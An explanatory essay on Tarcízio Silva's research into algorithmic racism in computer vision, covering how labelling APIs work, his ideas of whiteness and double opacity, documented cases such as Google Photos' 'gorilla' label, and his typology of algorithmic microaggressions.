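# Tarcízio Silva on computer vision, whiteness and opacity in machine learning

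## What did Tarcízio Silva study, and how do image-labelling systems work?

Tarcízio Silva is a Brazilian communication researcher who writes about racism in digital technology. Much of his work concerns computer vision (software that identifies objects, people, scenes or concepts in images) and its results for Black people. When such software gives a Black person an insulting label or fails to find their face, the companies responsible have tended to blame poor lighting or an unlucky set of training pictures. Silva treats these failures as racism and looks for their causes in the technology industry and the society around it. He makes this argument in three texts from 2019 and 2020.

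Silva came to the subject from media studies. He took a first degree in communication and cultural production, then a master's in contemporary communication and culture at the Federal University of Bahia (UFBA). By 2019 he was a doctoral student in human and social sciences at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), in greater São Paulo, and had co-founded IBPAD, a Brazilian institute for data research. According to the biographical note in Oliveira and Silva (2025), in *Tecnologias Emergentes*, he was still writing his thesis, on the anti-racist regulation of AI. His undated slides for a Brazilian Senate hearing, *Inteligência Artificial Responsável*, also list a technology policy fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation and research work at two Brazilian organisations, Desvelar and Sumaúma.

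Outside universities, Silva is best known for his book *Racismo Algorítmico: inteligência artificial e discriminação nas redes digitais* (Edições Sesc, 2022). The news site Brasil de Fato reported at its launch that it covers systems including facial recognition, photo filters and the models lenders use to grant credit. Júlio Araújo and three colleagues, who interviewed him about the book in *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, count it among the first critical overviews of the subject in Brazil.

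### The three texts

*Racismo Algorítmico em Plataformas Digitais*, the first of the three to appear, is a conceptual paper that Silva wrote for the sixth international symposium of LAVITS, a Latin American network for the study of surveillance, technology and society. A funding resolution by CGI.br (2019), Brazil's internet governance committee, lists the event as "VI Simpósio Internacional LAVITS: Assimetrias e (In)Visibilidades: Vigilância, Gênero e Raça", in Salvador from 26 to 28 June 2019. Silva asks whether psychologists' research on microaggressions, the routine slights that convey contempt for a racial group, can help people recognise and classify racism in automated systems. He tries the idea out on 12 documented cases from advertising, image search, language software, computer vision and chatbots, and makes no new measurements. A chapter with the same title appears in *Comunidades,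 algoritmos e ativismos digitais*, a collection he edited (Silva, 2020).

Five months after the symposium, Silva submitted an article to the *Revista da ABPN*, the journal of the Brazilian Association of Black Researchers, which published it in volume 12, number 31 (December 2019 to February 2020), pages 428 to 448. *Visão Computacional e Racismo Algorítmico* (Silva, 2020) maps nine published cases from December 2009 to March 2019 that users, journalists and researchers had brought to light. Silva asks why global companies with ample money and technical equipment keep producing racist results. He attributes this to whiteness, a position of racial privilege that passes for the universal norm, and to what he calls double opacity, the hiding of both race and the social side of technology.

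*APIs de Visão Computacional*, which reports the experiment, appeared in 2020 in *Logos*, a communication journal of the State University of Rio de Janeiro (volume 27, number 1). Silva and Mintz wrote it with six other co-authors. The team searched two image banks for "Brazilian", "Nigerian", "Austrian" and "Portuguese", and ran 16,000 of the stock photographs they found through the labelling services of Google, IBM and Microsoft. They wanted to know how the services differ and whether researchers could use such services to study how image banks depict a country. None of the article's six research questions mentions race. The team made the observations that matter most to Silva's argument, about Black women's hair and headwear, while browsing the pictures.

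The publication dates are a little misleading because the same eight people had already described this work in a report from a research workshop in Lisbon in 2019. The conference paper and the ABPN article, both single-author pieces, cite that report as one of their cases. When they mention labels that wrongly identified Black women's hair as wigs, they are drawing on work by Silva's own team, so the repetition is not independent confirmation.

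### How a photograph gets its labels

A labelling service receives a photograph and returns words that may name an object, a colour, a kind of scene or something more abstract. Different companies call these words labels, tags or classes.

Developers start with training data, which are pictures that someone has already labelled correctly. In Silva's example, they feed the system hundreds of images of the class "dog", then hundreds of one particular breed, and so on through the classes they want it to handle.

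Older programs followed rules written by a programmer, whereas in machine learning, as Silva and Mintz explain, the program infers its own procedure from a large set of examples. Nobody writes down what a dog looks like. In the usual method, the program predicts a label for a training image, compares it with the label that came with the image, and adjusts many internal numbers so that its next prediction will be slightly closer. After enough rounds, the numbers settle. These numbers make up the model, and they encode whatever patterns in the training images helped it predict the labels. The patterns may include the shape of a dog's ears, but also the lawn behind the dog if most of the dogs were on lawns.

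When given a new photograph, the model produces a list of labels, each with a confidence score that measures how strongly the model associates the label with the image. In a demonstration of IBM's service that Silva and Mintz reproduce, the labels for a picture of cloth included "fabric" and "gray color", at different levels of confidence. A high score means that the picture has a lot in common with the training pictures that carried the label, but the label can still be wrong.

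The scores reflect a limit that engineering cannot remove. Computer scientists call interpreting images an ill-posed problem because it has no single best solution, so a program can only offer more or less probable answers. Silva and Mintz conclude that any computed reading of an image reveals at least as much about the program as about the image.

In the ABPN article, Silva gave Google Vision a photograph of a beach, and he uses the result only to show what the technology does. The service returned labels for the sky, the sea and the horizon, and also for a holiday. The first three are visible in the picture, but the holiday is a guess about why people are on the beach. That guess probably comes from training pictures in which beaches and holidays went together. For someone who sells drinks on that beach, the same photograph shows a place of work. The holiday label harms nobody, but a label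 for a person can come about in the same way.

The labels a model gives therefore depend heavily on its training pictures and on the list of words available. A model with a label for "dog" and none for any breed will label every breed "dog". If no label suits a picture, the model may give the nearest one it has. Customers cannot easily find these gaps. IBM's service came with tens of thousands of ready-made labels, but Silva and Mintz report that the providers they studied disclosed neither the full list nor its length. The only way to learn how a service handled a subject was to send it pictures and look at the results, so Silva and Mintz had to test, or audit, the services from outside.

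Silva and Mintz argue that collecting more pictures from the web does not remove bias, because the web's omissions are systematic. They are replying to early defenders of machine learning, who claimed that a large enough volume of data would remove errors and biases. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as a collection grows, but a consistent slant remains. If nine in ten pictures labelled "family" showed white people, a developer who collected ten times as many from the same places would end up with the same proportion. A developer who notices the slant can correct it by choosing the pictures differently.

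### Why it matters that the labels are for sale

Training a good model takes more data and computing power than most firms have, so the large technology companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends images to the company's computers and gets labels back, usually for a fee based on the number of images. Silva writes that any developer with minimal knowledge could hire such services from IBM, Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

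Besides labelling images, the services could read text in a picture, recognise landmarks or celebrities, and flag violence or pornography, though no company offered all of these features. In Silva and Mintz's comparison, IBM and Microsoft estimated people's age and gender, which Google did not, and only Google searched the web for other copies of an image. IBM advertised its service to businesses with the example of sorting vehicle damage by type. These details describe the services in 2019, and the products have changed since.

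Silva sees the commercial arrangement as a large part of the problem. If a small company trains a poor model for its own app, the damage is limited to that app. But if one of a handful of suppliers attaches an insulting word to a certain kind of face or hair, the same word can appear in the products of every customer that relies on that supplier, and people who use those products will probably never learn whose label it was. Silva and Mintz write that thousands of individuals and firms can draw on one provider in this automatic, standardised way. They think this gives providers power beyond market share, since the companies that hold most of the data and the tools for interpreting it also come to shape how society is interpreted. Social media platforms extend this reach, since some run computer vision on every image users post to moderate content, target advertisements and describe pictures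 for people with impaired sight.

This part of the argument is based on the structure of the market. Neither article reports how many products use a given service or traces a bad label from the supplier to a user's screen. Customers may also filter the labels or use them only for internal sorting. It is reasonable to infer from how APIs work that errors spread as Silva fears, but he has not measured this.

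In the ABPN article, Silva deliberately concentrates on everyday technology: social media, personal computers and phone apps. Police and military uses are more obviously dangerous, and he regards them as connected. But he argues that everyday tools have their own effects. They accustom people to being identified by software, supply companies with material for training further systems, and cause small injuries that add up over time, harming self-esteem and mental health.

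### Algorithmic racism

Silva calls the whole problem algorithmic racism. Neither the conference paper nor the ABPN article defines the term in one sentence, but judging by how he uses it, he means the ways racism enters automated digital systems, grows stronger through them and becomes harder to see because of them. He does not require that anyone intended the result. Here he follows the data journalist Meredith Broussard, whom he quotes as arguing that people build unconscious biases into algorithms, rarely on purpose, and that the lack of intent does not excuse them.

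He had to argue for the term because most research on online racism was about what people post. Silva does not dismiss that work. He cites Luiz Valério Trindade's study of racism on Facebook in Brazil, which found that 81% of the victims were middle-class women and that 76.2% of the attackers had no previous relationship with the person they attacked. Such findings are useful for understanding abusers and their targets, but a researcher who looks only at abusive messages will see online racism as individuals behaving badly and miss racism that doesn't involve a message.

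His alternative comes from the American researcher Brendesha Tynes and her colleagues, who define online racism as a system of practices that preserves white people's political, cultural and economic power in digital space. They find it both in the interface, meaning the words and pictures that users see, and in the infrastructure behind it, including algorithms. Silva focuses on the infrastructure. Software now recommends content, recognises faces and processes images out of users' sight, and he thinks research on racism has to examine it.

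When a user posts a racist insult, others can report it, the platform can delete it, and the user can be held responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when a photo app labels a picture with an insult, because no one wrote the message. The people who chose the training images, drew up the list of labels, and released the product without testing it on enough Black faces all contributed, and each group can blame the others.

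The term covers more than its name suggests. Among the 12 cases in the conference paper, Silva includes Twitter's decision not to ban white-supremacist hate speech, for fear of affecting Republican politicians. As he describes it, the company made a choice about its rules, which has little in common technically with a mislabelled photograph. But both cases come from how a platform is run, not from anything a user posted. In an interview with Sesc São Paulo (2019), Silva said that identifying, diagnosing and repairing algorithmic racism is one important front, but that the question goes far beyond it.

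## How, in his account, do whiteness and opacity hide racist results?

Google and HP could easily have afforded to photograph a few thousand more Black people, or to test a product on some of them before selling it. In the ABPN article, Silva draws on Brazilian and American writing on race to explain why they did not, combining several older ideas with one of his own.

### From whiteness to double opacity

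Silva takes his idea of whiteness from Maria Aparecida Bento, a Brazilian psychologist whose 2002 thesis was about racism in companies and public bodies. In her account, white people defend their unnamed privilege through a "narcissistic pact", an agreement among equals that preserves the racial hierarchy. The pact takes hold easily in organisations, she argues, because they tend to conserve and reproduce what they already are. For example, a manager can keep an office white without thinking about race by hiring only people who seem to "fit in".

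To explain how people with so much influence over a society can fail to see how it treats others, Silva turns to the philosopher Charles Mills and his "epistemology of ignorance". Epistemology is the study of knowledge, and Mills used the phrase for ignorance that follows a pattern and is psychologically and socially useful to white people. Its ironic result is that they generally cannot understand the world they have made. On this view, engineers can be experts in image recognition and not know that their product fails on dark skin, because nothing in their working lives forces them to notice.

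Some popular beliefs make this ignorance respectable. Americans have colour-blindness, the claim that decent people no longer notice race, and Brazilians have the myth of racial democracy, the belief that centuries of mixing left the country without serious racial barriers. Silva regards both as ways of silencing discussion of race. He connects them to technochauvinism, Meredith Broussard's word for the belief that technology is always the solution. People who hold this belief usually also think computers are more objective than people.

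Someone who thinks computers are neutral will not look for a social cause when a photo app gives a Black user an insulting result. Someone who does look for one, but thinks race no longer matters, will settle on a cause other than racism. Silva calls this combination double opacity. In the 2025 interview *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, he adds that algorithmic racism is a further layer of structural racism that makes racial exploitation more opaque.

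Writers on machine learning usually mean something narrower by opacity. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced it to corporate or state secrecy, most people's inability to read code, and the workings of trained models, which involve so many interacting numbers that even an expert cannot follow them as steps of reasoning. Disclosure, education and better tools for explaining models would each help with part of this, but none would be enough to end double opacity. Nobody might ask how many of the people in a company's training pictures were Black, even if the company published the pictures, its code and a perfect explanation of every label.

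Silva talks of opening the "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot. He uses the phrase in the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's broad sense, in which opening the box includes finding the social norms and ideologies that went into the design.

### Nine cases, and what the companies replied

Silva supports the argument with a table of nine well-known cases.

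| Date | What happened | How Silva classifies the harm |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | HP's face tracking misses a Black user | Dehumanisation, invisibility |
| July 2015 | Google Photos labels Black people "gorillas" | Racist association, dehumanisation |
| March 2017 | Robots cannot find a Black woman's face | Dehumanisation, invisibility |
| April 2017 | FaceApp lightens skin to beautify selfies | Eurocentric idea of beauty, dehumanisation |
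| February 2018 | APIs misjudge Black women's gender and age | Eurocentric idea of gender and age |
| June 2018 | Kairos withdraws its "diversity" app | Essentialist racial typology |
| January 2019 | APIs read negative emotions in Black faces | Eurocentric perception, stereotyping |
| February 2019 | Google Vision takes Black hair for a wig | Cultural appropriation, dehumanisation |
| March 2019 | Vision systems for self-driving cars detect dark-skinned pedestrians less well | Dehumanisation, physical danger |

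Another column gives the causes, under a heading with the word "technical" in quotation marks. For eight of the nine cases, Silva lists an insufficient database and a lack of testing. For the ninth, Kairos, he blames racial categories centred on the United States. He adds that Google's "gorilla" pictures may have included deliberately racist associations, and that the wig label may come from photographs of white people in afro wigs at parties and carnival.

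The HP case began with a YouTube video in which a Black man and a white woman tried out the face tracking on an HP computer. The camera tracked her face but not his. In *HP probes 'racist' webcams* (2009), The Register quoted the reply from HP's Tony Welch, who explained that the software measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and might struggle with "insufficient foreground lighting". But slfisher pointed out in *'Our Laptops Aren't Racist,' HP Says* that the two people were in the same room, at the same angle and in the same light. Poor lighting may well have made the contrast on his face too faint for the software, but it was good enough for hers. Welch did not explain why HP sold a camera that needed better light for some customers than for others. People could discover the fault without seeing any code, which is a good reason to think that something other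 than technical opacity had hidden it.

FaceApp, a selfie-editing program, offered a "hot" filter that was supposed to make people more attractive, and it lightened their skin. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Goncharov, apologised in The Independent for a "side-effect of the underlying neural network" that he attributed to bias in the training set. The company renamed the filter "Spark" to remove the implied praise. Silva objects that Goncharov's explanation treats the training data as a given, when choosing it is part of making the product. He also notes that in 2019, when the app became popular again in Brazil, its ageing feature was still lightening Black faces.

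In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Silva writes that the Google engineer who apologised promised no concrete action. This is a little unfair, because Business 2 Community quotes the engineer, Yonatan Zunger, as saying that Google was "working on longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. In 2018 journalists at Wired found that Google had simply removed "gorilla" from the labels the app could give.

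Five years later the block was still there. For *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images in Google Photos, which found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Lemurs were the only primates it recognised. Apple's app performed similarly, returning a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Google Lens, a separate tool, did not name a gorilla either, but it did bring up other photographs of gorillas, so the software could apparently recognise the animal.

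Google has since changed the search, so the 2023 result may not hold for the newer version. According to McHugh-Johnson's *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos* (2026), the Ask Photos feature uses Google's Gemini models. Ars Technica reported in *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) that users would be able to switch back to the classic search.

Silva sees such replies as ways of avoiding responsibility, but the Google case is harder to judge than he allows. Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people rarely need to find a gorilla and the insult does real harm. That seems right as an emergency measure, but after eight years the block had prevented anyone outside Google from checking whether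 the recognition had improved.

### Two kinds of invisibility

Black users are literally invisible in these cases because the camera or robot does not detect their faces. Whiteness is invisible in a different sense. People see white skin but do not remark on it as a race because it stands for people in general, and this silence protects the privileges that go with it. Silva illustrates the contrast with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, whose face several robots failed to find at technology fairs. When she later put on a featureless white mask, the software detected it.

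Being seen can also be a disadvantage. Silva points out that surveillance has long singled out Black people for control, so a person whom a photo app fails to detect may still face excessive monitoring by police cameras. Who benefits from visibility depends on what the system is for, which complicates any plan to solve the problem by making software better at recognising Black faces.

### What does whiteness explain that bad data does not?

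Silva inferred the causes in his table from outside the companies. Two former Google employees have since supported his inference about Google Photos, telling The New York Times that the training collection had too few photographs of Black people and that the company had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch. His inference about HP is weaker, because Welch described a way of measuring contrast and Silva offers no evidence about the pictures used to develop it.

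Outsiders often cannot tell why an image classifier produces racist results. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril found that darkening a cartoon character's skin was usually enough to make Google Vision label it an animal. The test shows that skin colour triggered the label, but not whether the training pictures were unbalanced, the people who labelled them used racist tropes, or the engineers never optimised for fairness. Kayser-Bril concludes that only an independent audit could determine the cause.

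Even if unbalanced data caused all eight failures, Silva would probably ask why several companies made the same mistake over ten years. His explanation is that the people in charge pictured their customers as white. He quotes Bento's remark that the white person does not see Black people, does not remember them and has never thought about them. In *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital* he adds that companies successfully pass off frequent errors as isolated cases because the people harmed belong to marginalised groups. When asked whether big technology companies act from negligence, for profit or as a political project, he said the evidence pointed to a combination.

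The computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026), in *Imagens que a máquina lê, mundos que ela apaga*, gives this a more technical basis. She argues that choices of data, performance measures and decision thresholds can continue epistemicide, the destruction of a people's knowledge and ways of living. She calls this computational epistemicide. Training pushes a model towards a numerical goal, and the model does not learn to recognise what makes no difference to that goal. If two in every hundred test faces are Black and the model misses both but recognises all the others, it still scores 98%, and a team that looks only at the overall score will not see the failure. Da Hora therefore thinks that correcting bias in a dataset is not enough, because the dataset already reflects a decision about who matters. Her essay is conceptual, however, and does not measure how often this happens.

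A more ordinary explanation, which requires no racial pact, is that testing costs money, companies are in a hurry, and they neglect customers who they think will bring in little revenue. Silva cannot rule this out, because he chose his nine cases on the grounds that they harmed Black people, and they allow no comparison with other neglected groups. He also reports no interviews with anyone who built the products. He relies on public replies and on figures showing that Silicon Valley's workforce does not reflect the American population, and he applies to California an account of whiteness that Bento developed in Brazil.

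Better evidence could separate the two explanations. If haste and cost alone explain the errors, software should do about equally badly on groups that are equally rare in the training data, whereas if whiteness also contributes, errors should follow racial hierarchy even between groups of the same size. Products made by Brazilian companies would be a good test, because most Brazilians identify as Black or mixed-race and a firm there has a strong commercial reason to serve them. Internal records would help most, especially if they showed that someone had raised the problem before launch and how managers responded.

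A later episode fits both the commercial explanation and the one based on whiteness. Years after the gorilla label, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a former employee who spoke to The New York Times, and the company fixed the fault before users had access. Google may have learned from the scandal to test, as the commercial explanation would predict, but the same confusion had still appeared in a second product. The explanations can also overlap, since race may affect whom a company considers a marginal customer. On present evidence, whiteness is a plausible reason for the neglect, but Silva has not shown that it was the decisive one.

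### What he wants done

Unbalanced data is only part of the problem, so companies can't fix it just by collecting more pictures. Google tried this in 2019 for a face-recognition feature on its phones, and its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students to get enough scans of dark skin. Silva looks to changes in who designs technology and what they know about race. He singles out Buolamwini's audits and two projects by Black developers.

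Alciné launched black.af in 2018 to build digital tools for social support, justice and online commerce. Silva connects it with critical race theory, an American school of legal thought that treats the experience of people who face racism as a source of knowledge. He reports the project's aims but no results.

In the other project, Kairos, a face-recognition company then run by Brian Brackeen, withdrew an app that took a selfie and returned percentages for Black, White, Asian, Hispanic and "Other". By the company's count, over 10 million people had used it, twice the number Silva gives. In *Karios retires diversity recognition app*, the company admitted that its categories fell short of the real diversity of culture and race. It also worried that such entertainment blurred into police use of face recognition, which Brackeen opposed. The fault lay in the list of categories, so more photographs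 would not have helped. This makes Kairos the best case in the table for Silva's claim that the problem goes deeper than data.

The case is also awkward for anyone who expects diverse hiring to be enough, since the company that released the app had a Black chief executive. Silva can answer that whiteness is a set of norms that Black people may absorb too, and he calls for education that tackles its internalisation by both white and Black people. He takes the idea of racial literacy in technology from Jessie Daniels, Mutale Nkonde and Darakhshan Mir. Staff would learn how structural racism works in algorithms, how to handle racially tense situations at work, and how to act to reduce harm. He also considers regulation and transparency necessary, but says little in 2019 about what the rules should be.

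Silva is more specific in *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, where he argues that companies should be strictly liable for algorithmic systems. They would have to repair the damage a product does without victims having to prove intent, which would make the excuses of HP and FaceApp largely irrelevant. He warns that regulation still depends on enforcement, evidence and public pressure. He now wants Microsoft, IBM and Google broken up, doubts that the world needs an anti-racist ChatGPT, and thinks his own 2022 book was too mild about how people should respond.

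## What does he mean by algorithmic microaggressions?

In the 2019 conference paper, Silva borrows the word "microaggression" from psychiatry. An algorithmic microaggression is a routine racial slight that reaches someone through an automated system, such as an insulting label or a page of search results with no Black people in it. HP's camera failing to follow a Black man's face is another example, even though nobody insulted him or refused to serve him. Silva thinks much of the racial discrimination in algorithms takes this form.

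### From psychiatry to the internet

The American psychiatrist Chester Pierce proposed the idea of microaggressions in 1970. Psychiatrists already studied the defensive mechanisms of people under pressure, and Pierce wanted them to study the "offensive mechanisms" of the people applying it. He wrote, in a passage that Silva quotes, that "most offensive actions are not gross and crippling". They are subtle, and they do harm through constant repetition. Pierce held education and the mass media largely responsible. In *Algorithmic Microaggressions* (2022), the philosophers McClure and Wald quote one of his later examples, a commercial in which a Black man pumps the petrol and a white man drives the car. One such advert means little, but a child who sees hundreds of them learns to expect Black people to serve white people.

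The psychologist Derald Wing Sue later specified that microaggressions can be verbal, behavioural or environmental, and deliberate or not. He divided them into three classes. A microinsult is a rude or insensitive message that demeans someone's racial heritage. A microinvalidation denies or dismisses a person's thoughts, feelings or experiences. A microassault is an open attack meant to hurt, such as name-calling or deliberate avoidance.

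Silva takes two more classes from Brendesha Tynes and her colleagues, whose definition of online racism he also uses. Miseducation is online learning material that demeans people of colour or leaves them out, usually by accident. Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Silva notes that intent is hard to prove, especially when that intent is spread across platforms and algorithms, so researchers tend to treat deliberate and accidental falsehoods together.

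The prefix "micro" refers to how common these slights are and where they happen, not to how mild they are. They usually happen to one person or in a small or private setting, where the offender can avoid blame because there are few witnesses and he can always claim that he was joking.

Silva describes seven common types, mostly with examples from life offline:

- **Assumption of criminality:** a shop guard follows a Black customer around. Silva counts this among the most pervasive types in Brazil.
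- **Denial of racial realities:** someone answers a complaint of racism by claiming not to see colour, or by calling Brazil a racial democracy.
- **Assumption of intellectual inferiority:** colleagues take it for granted that a Black student got in through affirmative action.
- **Pathologisation of cultural values:** Brazilian scholars used psychiatric terms to describe candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion.
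- **Exoticisation:** people treat a racial group as strange or alluring, which for women often means sexualising them.
- **Denial of citizenship:** people treat someone as a foreigner in their own country, or give white customers better service.
- **Exclusion or isolation:** colleagues or classmates make someone feel that they do not belong.

### The twelve cases

| Case | Type | Class |
|---|---|---|
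| Google's advertising system shows adverts hinting at arrest records beside names common among Black Americans | Assumption of criminality | Microinsult |
| Google Images sexualises "black girls" | Exoticisation, denial of citizenship | Microinsult |
| Facebook hides protests against racist policing | Denial of racial realities | Microinvalidation |
| Google Photos labels Black people "gorillas" | Denial of citizenship | Microinsult |
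| Microsoft's chatbot turns racist in under a day | Various | Microinsult |
| Robots miss a Black woman's face, and vision systems misjudge Black women's gender and age | Denial of citizenship, exclusion | Microinvalidation |
| Image banks leave out Black people and families | Denial of racial realities | Microinvalidation, misinformation |
| A selfie app equates beauty with whiteness | Exoticisation, exclusion | Microinsult, microinvalidation |
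| Vision APIs take Black hair for wigs | Exoticisation | Microinvalidation, miseducation |
| Language software is biased against Black speech and subjects | Pathologisation of cultural values | Miseducation |
| Emotion software gives Black athletes negative emotions | Assumption of criminality | Microinsult |
| Twitter declines to ban white-supremacist hate speech | Denial of racial realities, exclusion | Miseducation, misinformation |

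Silva does not class any of the 12 as a microassault, although some are very offensive. Sue's definition of a microassault requires intent to hurt, which is hard to attribute to a photo app.

The Facebook case dates from 2014, when people in Ferguson, Missouri, were protesting after a police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager. The protests were prominent in the press and on social media, but they did not appear in Facebook's list of widely discussed subjects, which Silva calls Top Trends. He relies on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote that the stories had failed to meet a secret formula for "relevance" that changed every week. Silva classifies the omission as a microinvalidation because it treated something of great importance to Black Americans as if it hardly mattered. He asks how the unpunished killing of young people could not be "relevant". The formula might also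 have pushed down other grim news, such as floods or plane crashes, and Silva offers no comparison that would rule this out. If it did, race would not explain the omission, though the effect on the protesters' visibility would have been the same.

The image-bank case comes from Desabafo Social, a Brazilian collective that made a series of videos called "Vamos conversar, bancos de imagens?" ("Shall we talk, image banks?"). Its members filmed themselves searching Shutterstock, Getty Images, iStock and DepositPhotos for simple words like "family" and "babies", and the results showed almost only white people. Silva classifies this as both a microinvalidation and misinformation. The misinformation label makes sense because the results for "family" give a false impression of what families in Brazil look like. He expects the error to spread, since bloggers, advertisers and journalists who cannot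 afford their own photographs will publish what the image banks show them. Anyone can repeat these searches, but Silva gives no counts from the videos.

Silva's discussion of Google Images draws on *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), in which the information scholar Safiya Noble showed that searches for Black and Latina girls returned sexualised pictures. He classes the results as a microinsult, and also as exoticisation because racism here combines with misogyny. He lists denial of citizenship too, but does not explain why. *Racismo algorítmico e microagressões nas redes sociais* (Araújo, 2024) recounts something that may explain why: Noble struggled to find statistics, reputable organisations or scholarship about Black girls among the pornography. A Black girl looking for information about people like herself got results meant for somebody else. Silva rejects the defence that search results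 only reflect what websites publish, because the company's software ranks the results and most people look only at the first few.

### Room for denial

With both microaggressions and algorithmic decisions, whoever is responsible can easily deny intent. A shop guard can say he watches everyone, and Facebook could point to a formula that no outsider could inspect. The person affected has a suspicion they can't prove, and colour-blindness makes it even harder to voice, which is close to what Silva later called double opacity.

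Automated slights leave records, which is an advantage for researchers. Silva cites Lau and Williams's 2010 review of research methods, which noted that archives may be more reliable than people's own accounts but that few studies of microaggressions used them. Unlike a remark made in a shop, a search can be repeated by anyone with one word changed. McClure and Wald give an example from 2016, when a Twitter user searched Google Images for "three Black teens" and got mugshots, while "three white teens" brought up smiling teenagers playing sport.

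### Can software commit a microaggression?

McClure and Wald use a structural definition of microaggression, in which a slight counts because it helps to keep a group in a subordinate position. Some theorists instead define a microaggression by the bias, conscious or not, of the person who commits it. Under that definition, software could commit one only if it had mental states. McClure and Wald compare algorithms to buildings. A university corridor hung only with portraits of white professors, for example, can make Black students feel unwelcome, even if nobody chose the portraits for that purpose.

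McClure and Wald's definition includes slights that no member of the targeted group experiences. Twitter's image-cropping software tended to centre white faces, and they count this as a microaggression even when the only person looking is white, because it makes the absence of Black people seem normal. Silva is more concerned with slights that users suffer or witness.

McClure and Wald hold the company responsible, much as people are responsible for an animal they train and use without fully controlling it. *Microaggressions as Negligence* offers a simpler test. It argues that most microaggressions are wrong because the harm was reasonably foreseeable and avoidable, whatever anyone intended. Several of Silva's cases seem to meet this test. By 2017, after the failures at HP and Google, any company launching a face app could have foreseen problems with dark skin and tested the app on Black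 users first. On this view the fault lies in the company's carelessness in releasing the software, so the software itself does not have to "commit" anything.

The "gorilla" label fits the scheme badly because it is exactly the kind of gross insult that Pierce contrasted with microaggressions. McClure (2020) writes in *Escalating Linguistic Violence* that verbal microaggressions may seem neutral or even complimentary in isolation, but this label is plainly insulting on its own. Silva calls it a microinsult, though its content is that of a microassault and only the lack of intent keeps it out of that class. Sue's classes are based on the assumption that an openly racist message comes from someone who means it. Software can produce the message without the motive, and none of the five classes was designed for that combination. McClure and Wald exclude faulty oxygen sensors from their account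 because a single wrong reading on dark skin is dangerous, without any accumulation. By the same reasoning, the "gorilla" label is too serious to be a microaggression.

McClure and Wald's discussion of remedies best shows what the concept adds to the ordinary word "bias". When Google's autocomplete offered insulting endings to searches about minorities, the company removed them, which could leave users with no suggestions at all about those groups. McClure and Wald call this an erasure microaggression, because the fix for a stereotype removed the group itself from the suggestions. They propose that experts, including people who have experienced discrimination, write suggestions instead, so that "Why are Black women" might continue with "underrepresented in business?" That would give the experts considerable influence over what people search for, though McClure and Wald reply that Google's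 existing choices are not neutral either.

They also write that nobody had previously seen such cases as microaggressions. Silva had done so in Portuguese three years earlier, but he is not in their bibliography. *Black Women's Experiences with Algorithmic Microaggressions* also uses the idea. This Mozilla Festival paper by Nias, Sampson and Ogburu-Ogbonnaya, from Spelman College in Atlanta, describes how a biased system leads to a slight against a Black woman.

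### How Brazilian researchers have used it

Araújo applies Silva's categories to a case from October 2023. Renata Souza, a Black state deputy in Rio de Janeiro, asked an image generator for a Pixar-style picture of a Black woman in a favela, with Afro hair and African-print clothes. The picture showed the woman holding a gun. Souza called it algorithmic racism on Instagram, and Araújo collected comments on her post and on two newspapers' posts about it. Some commenters blamed her for using the word "favela", others accused her of editing the picture or said the woman must be a police officer, and one insisted that artificial intelligence does not lie.

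The comments show how readily people make excuses for a company. But Araújo mostly classifies what people wrote, and Silva thought researchers had overemphasised that kind of online racism. His categories also overlap heavily. Araújo finds four of the classes and five of the seven types in the comments accusing Souza of faking the picture, so the scheme does little to distinguish one comment from another.

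Other Brazilian authors use the concept more loosely. Machado and Ferreira Júnior, in *Racismo algorítmico e sociedade de plataformas*, cite Silva's 2022 book for the claim that databases, interfaces and recommendations reproduce microaggressions. They then examine how a human rights committee in Brazil's Congress dealt with the problem, and find its work limited. In *Direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias* (2025), a conference volume from the Catholic University of Pernambuco, Luiz Fernando Pinto Santos and Caio Augusto Souza Lara extend the term to facial recognition by the police. This stretches it too far, since a false match can lead to an arrest, which is serious even if it happens only once.

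### Do users experience these results as slights?

Silva's classification leaves this open, and he asks what everyday users perceive and how they can defend themselves. The question matters because psychologists disagree about how much harm even microaggressions between people do.

In 2017 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld challenged five assumptions behind microaggression research. He argued that researchers had not defined microaggressions clearly, had not shown that most members of minorities interpret them negatively, and had inferred prejudice in people who might have none. They also relied too much on recipients' reports and had not established that microaggressions damage mental health. Sue replied that the experience of people who face racism is itself evidence. Monnica Williams, a clinical psychologist, answered in 2020 that studies did link microaggressions to prejudice in those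 who commit them and to poorer mental health in those who receive them. Akagi (2023) defends a structural account but accepts that researchers do not yet understand well how microaggressions might contribute to racial gaps in health.

Lilienfeld's point about prejudice has little force against Silva, whose argument does not require software to be prejudiced, and saved search results reduce the dependence on personal reports. The objection about definitions is more damaging, because Silva does not explain why the "gorilla" label is a denial of citizenship or check whether a second person would classify his cases the same way. The result of such a check would also depend on who did it. In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), Black participants recognised slights in posts such as "Why do Black people like watermelon?" that non-Black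 participants missed.

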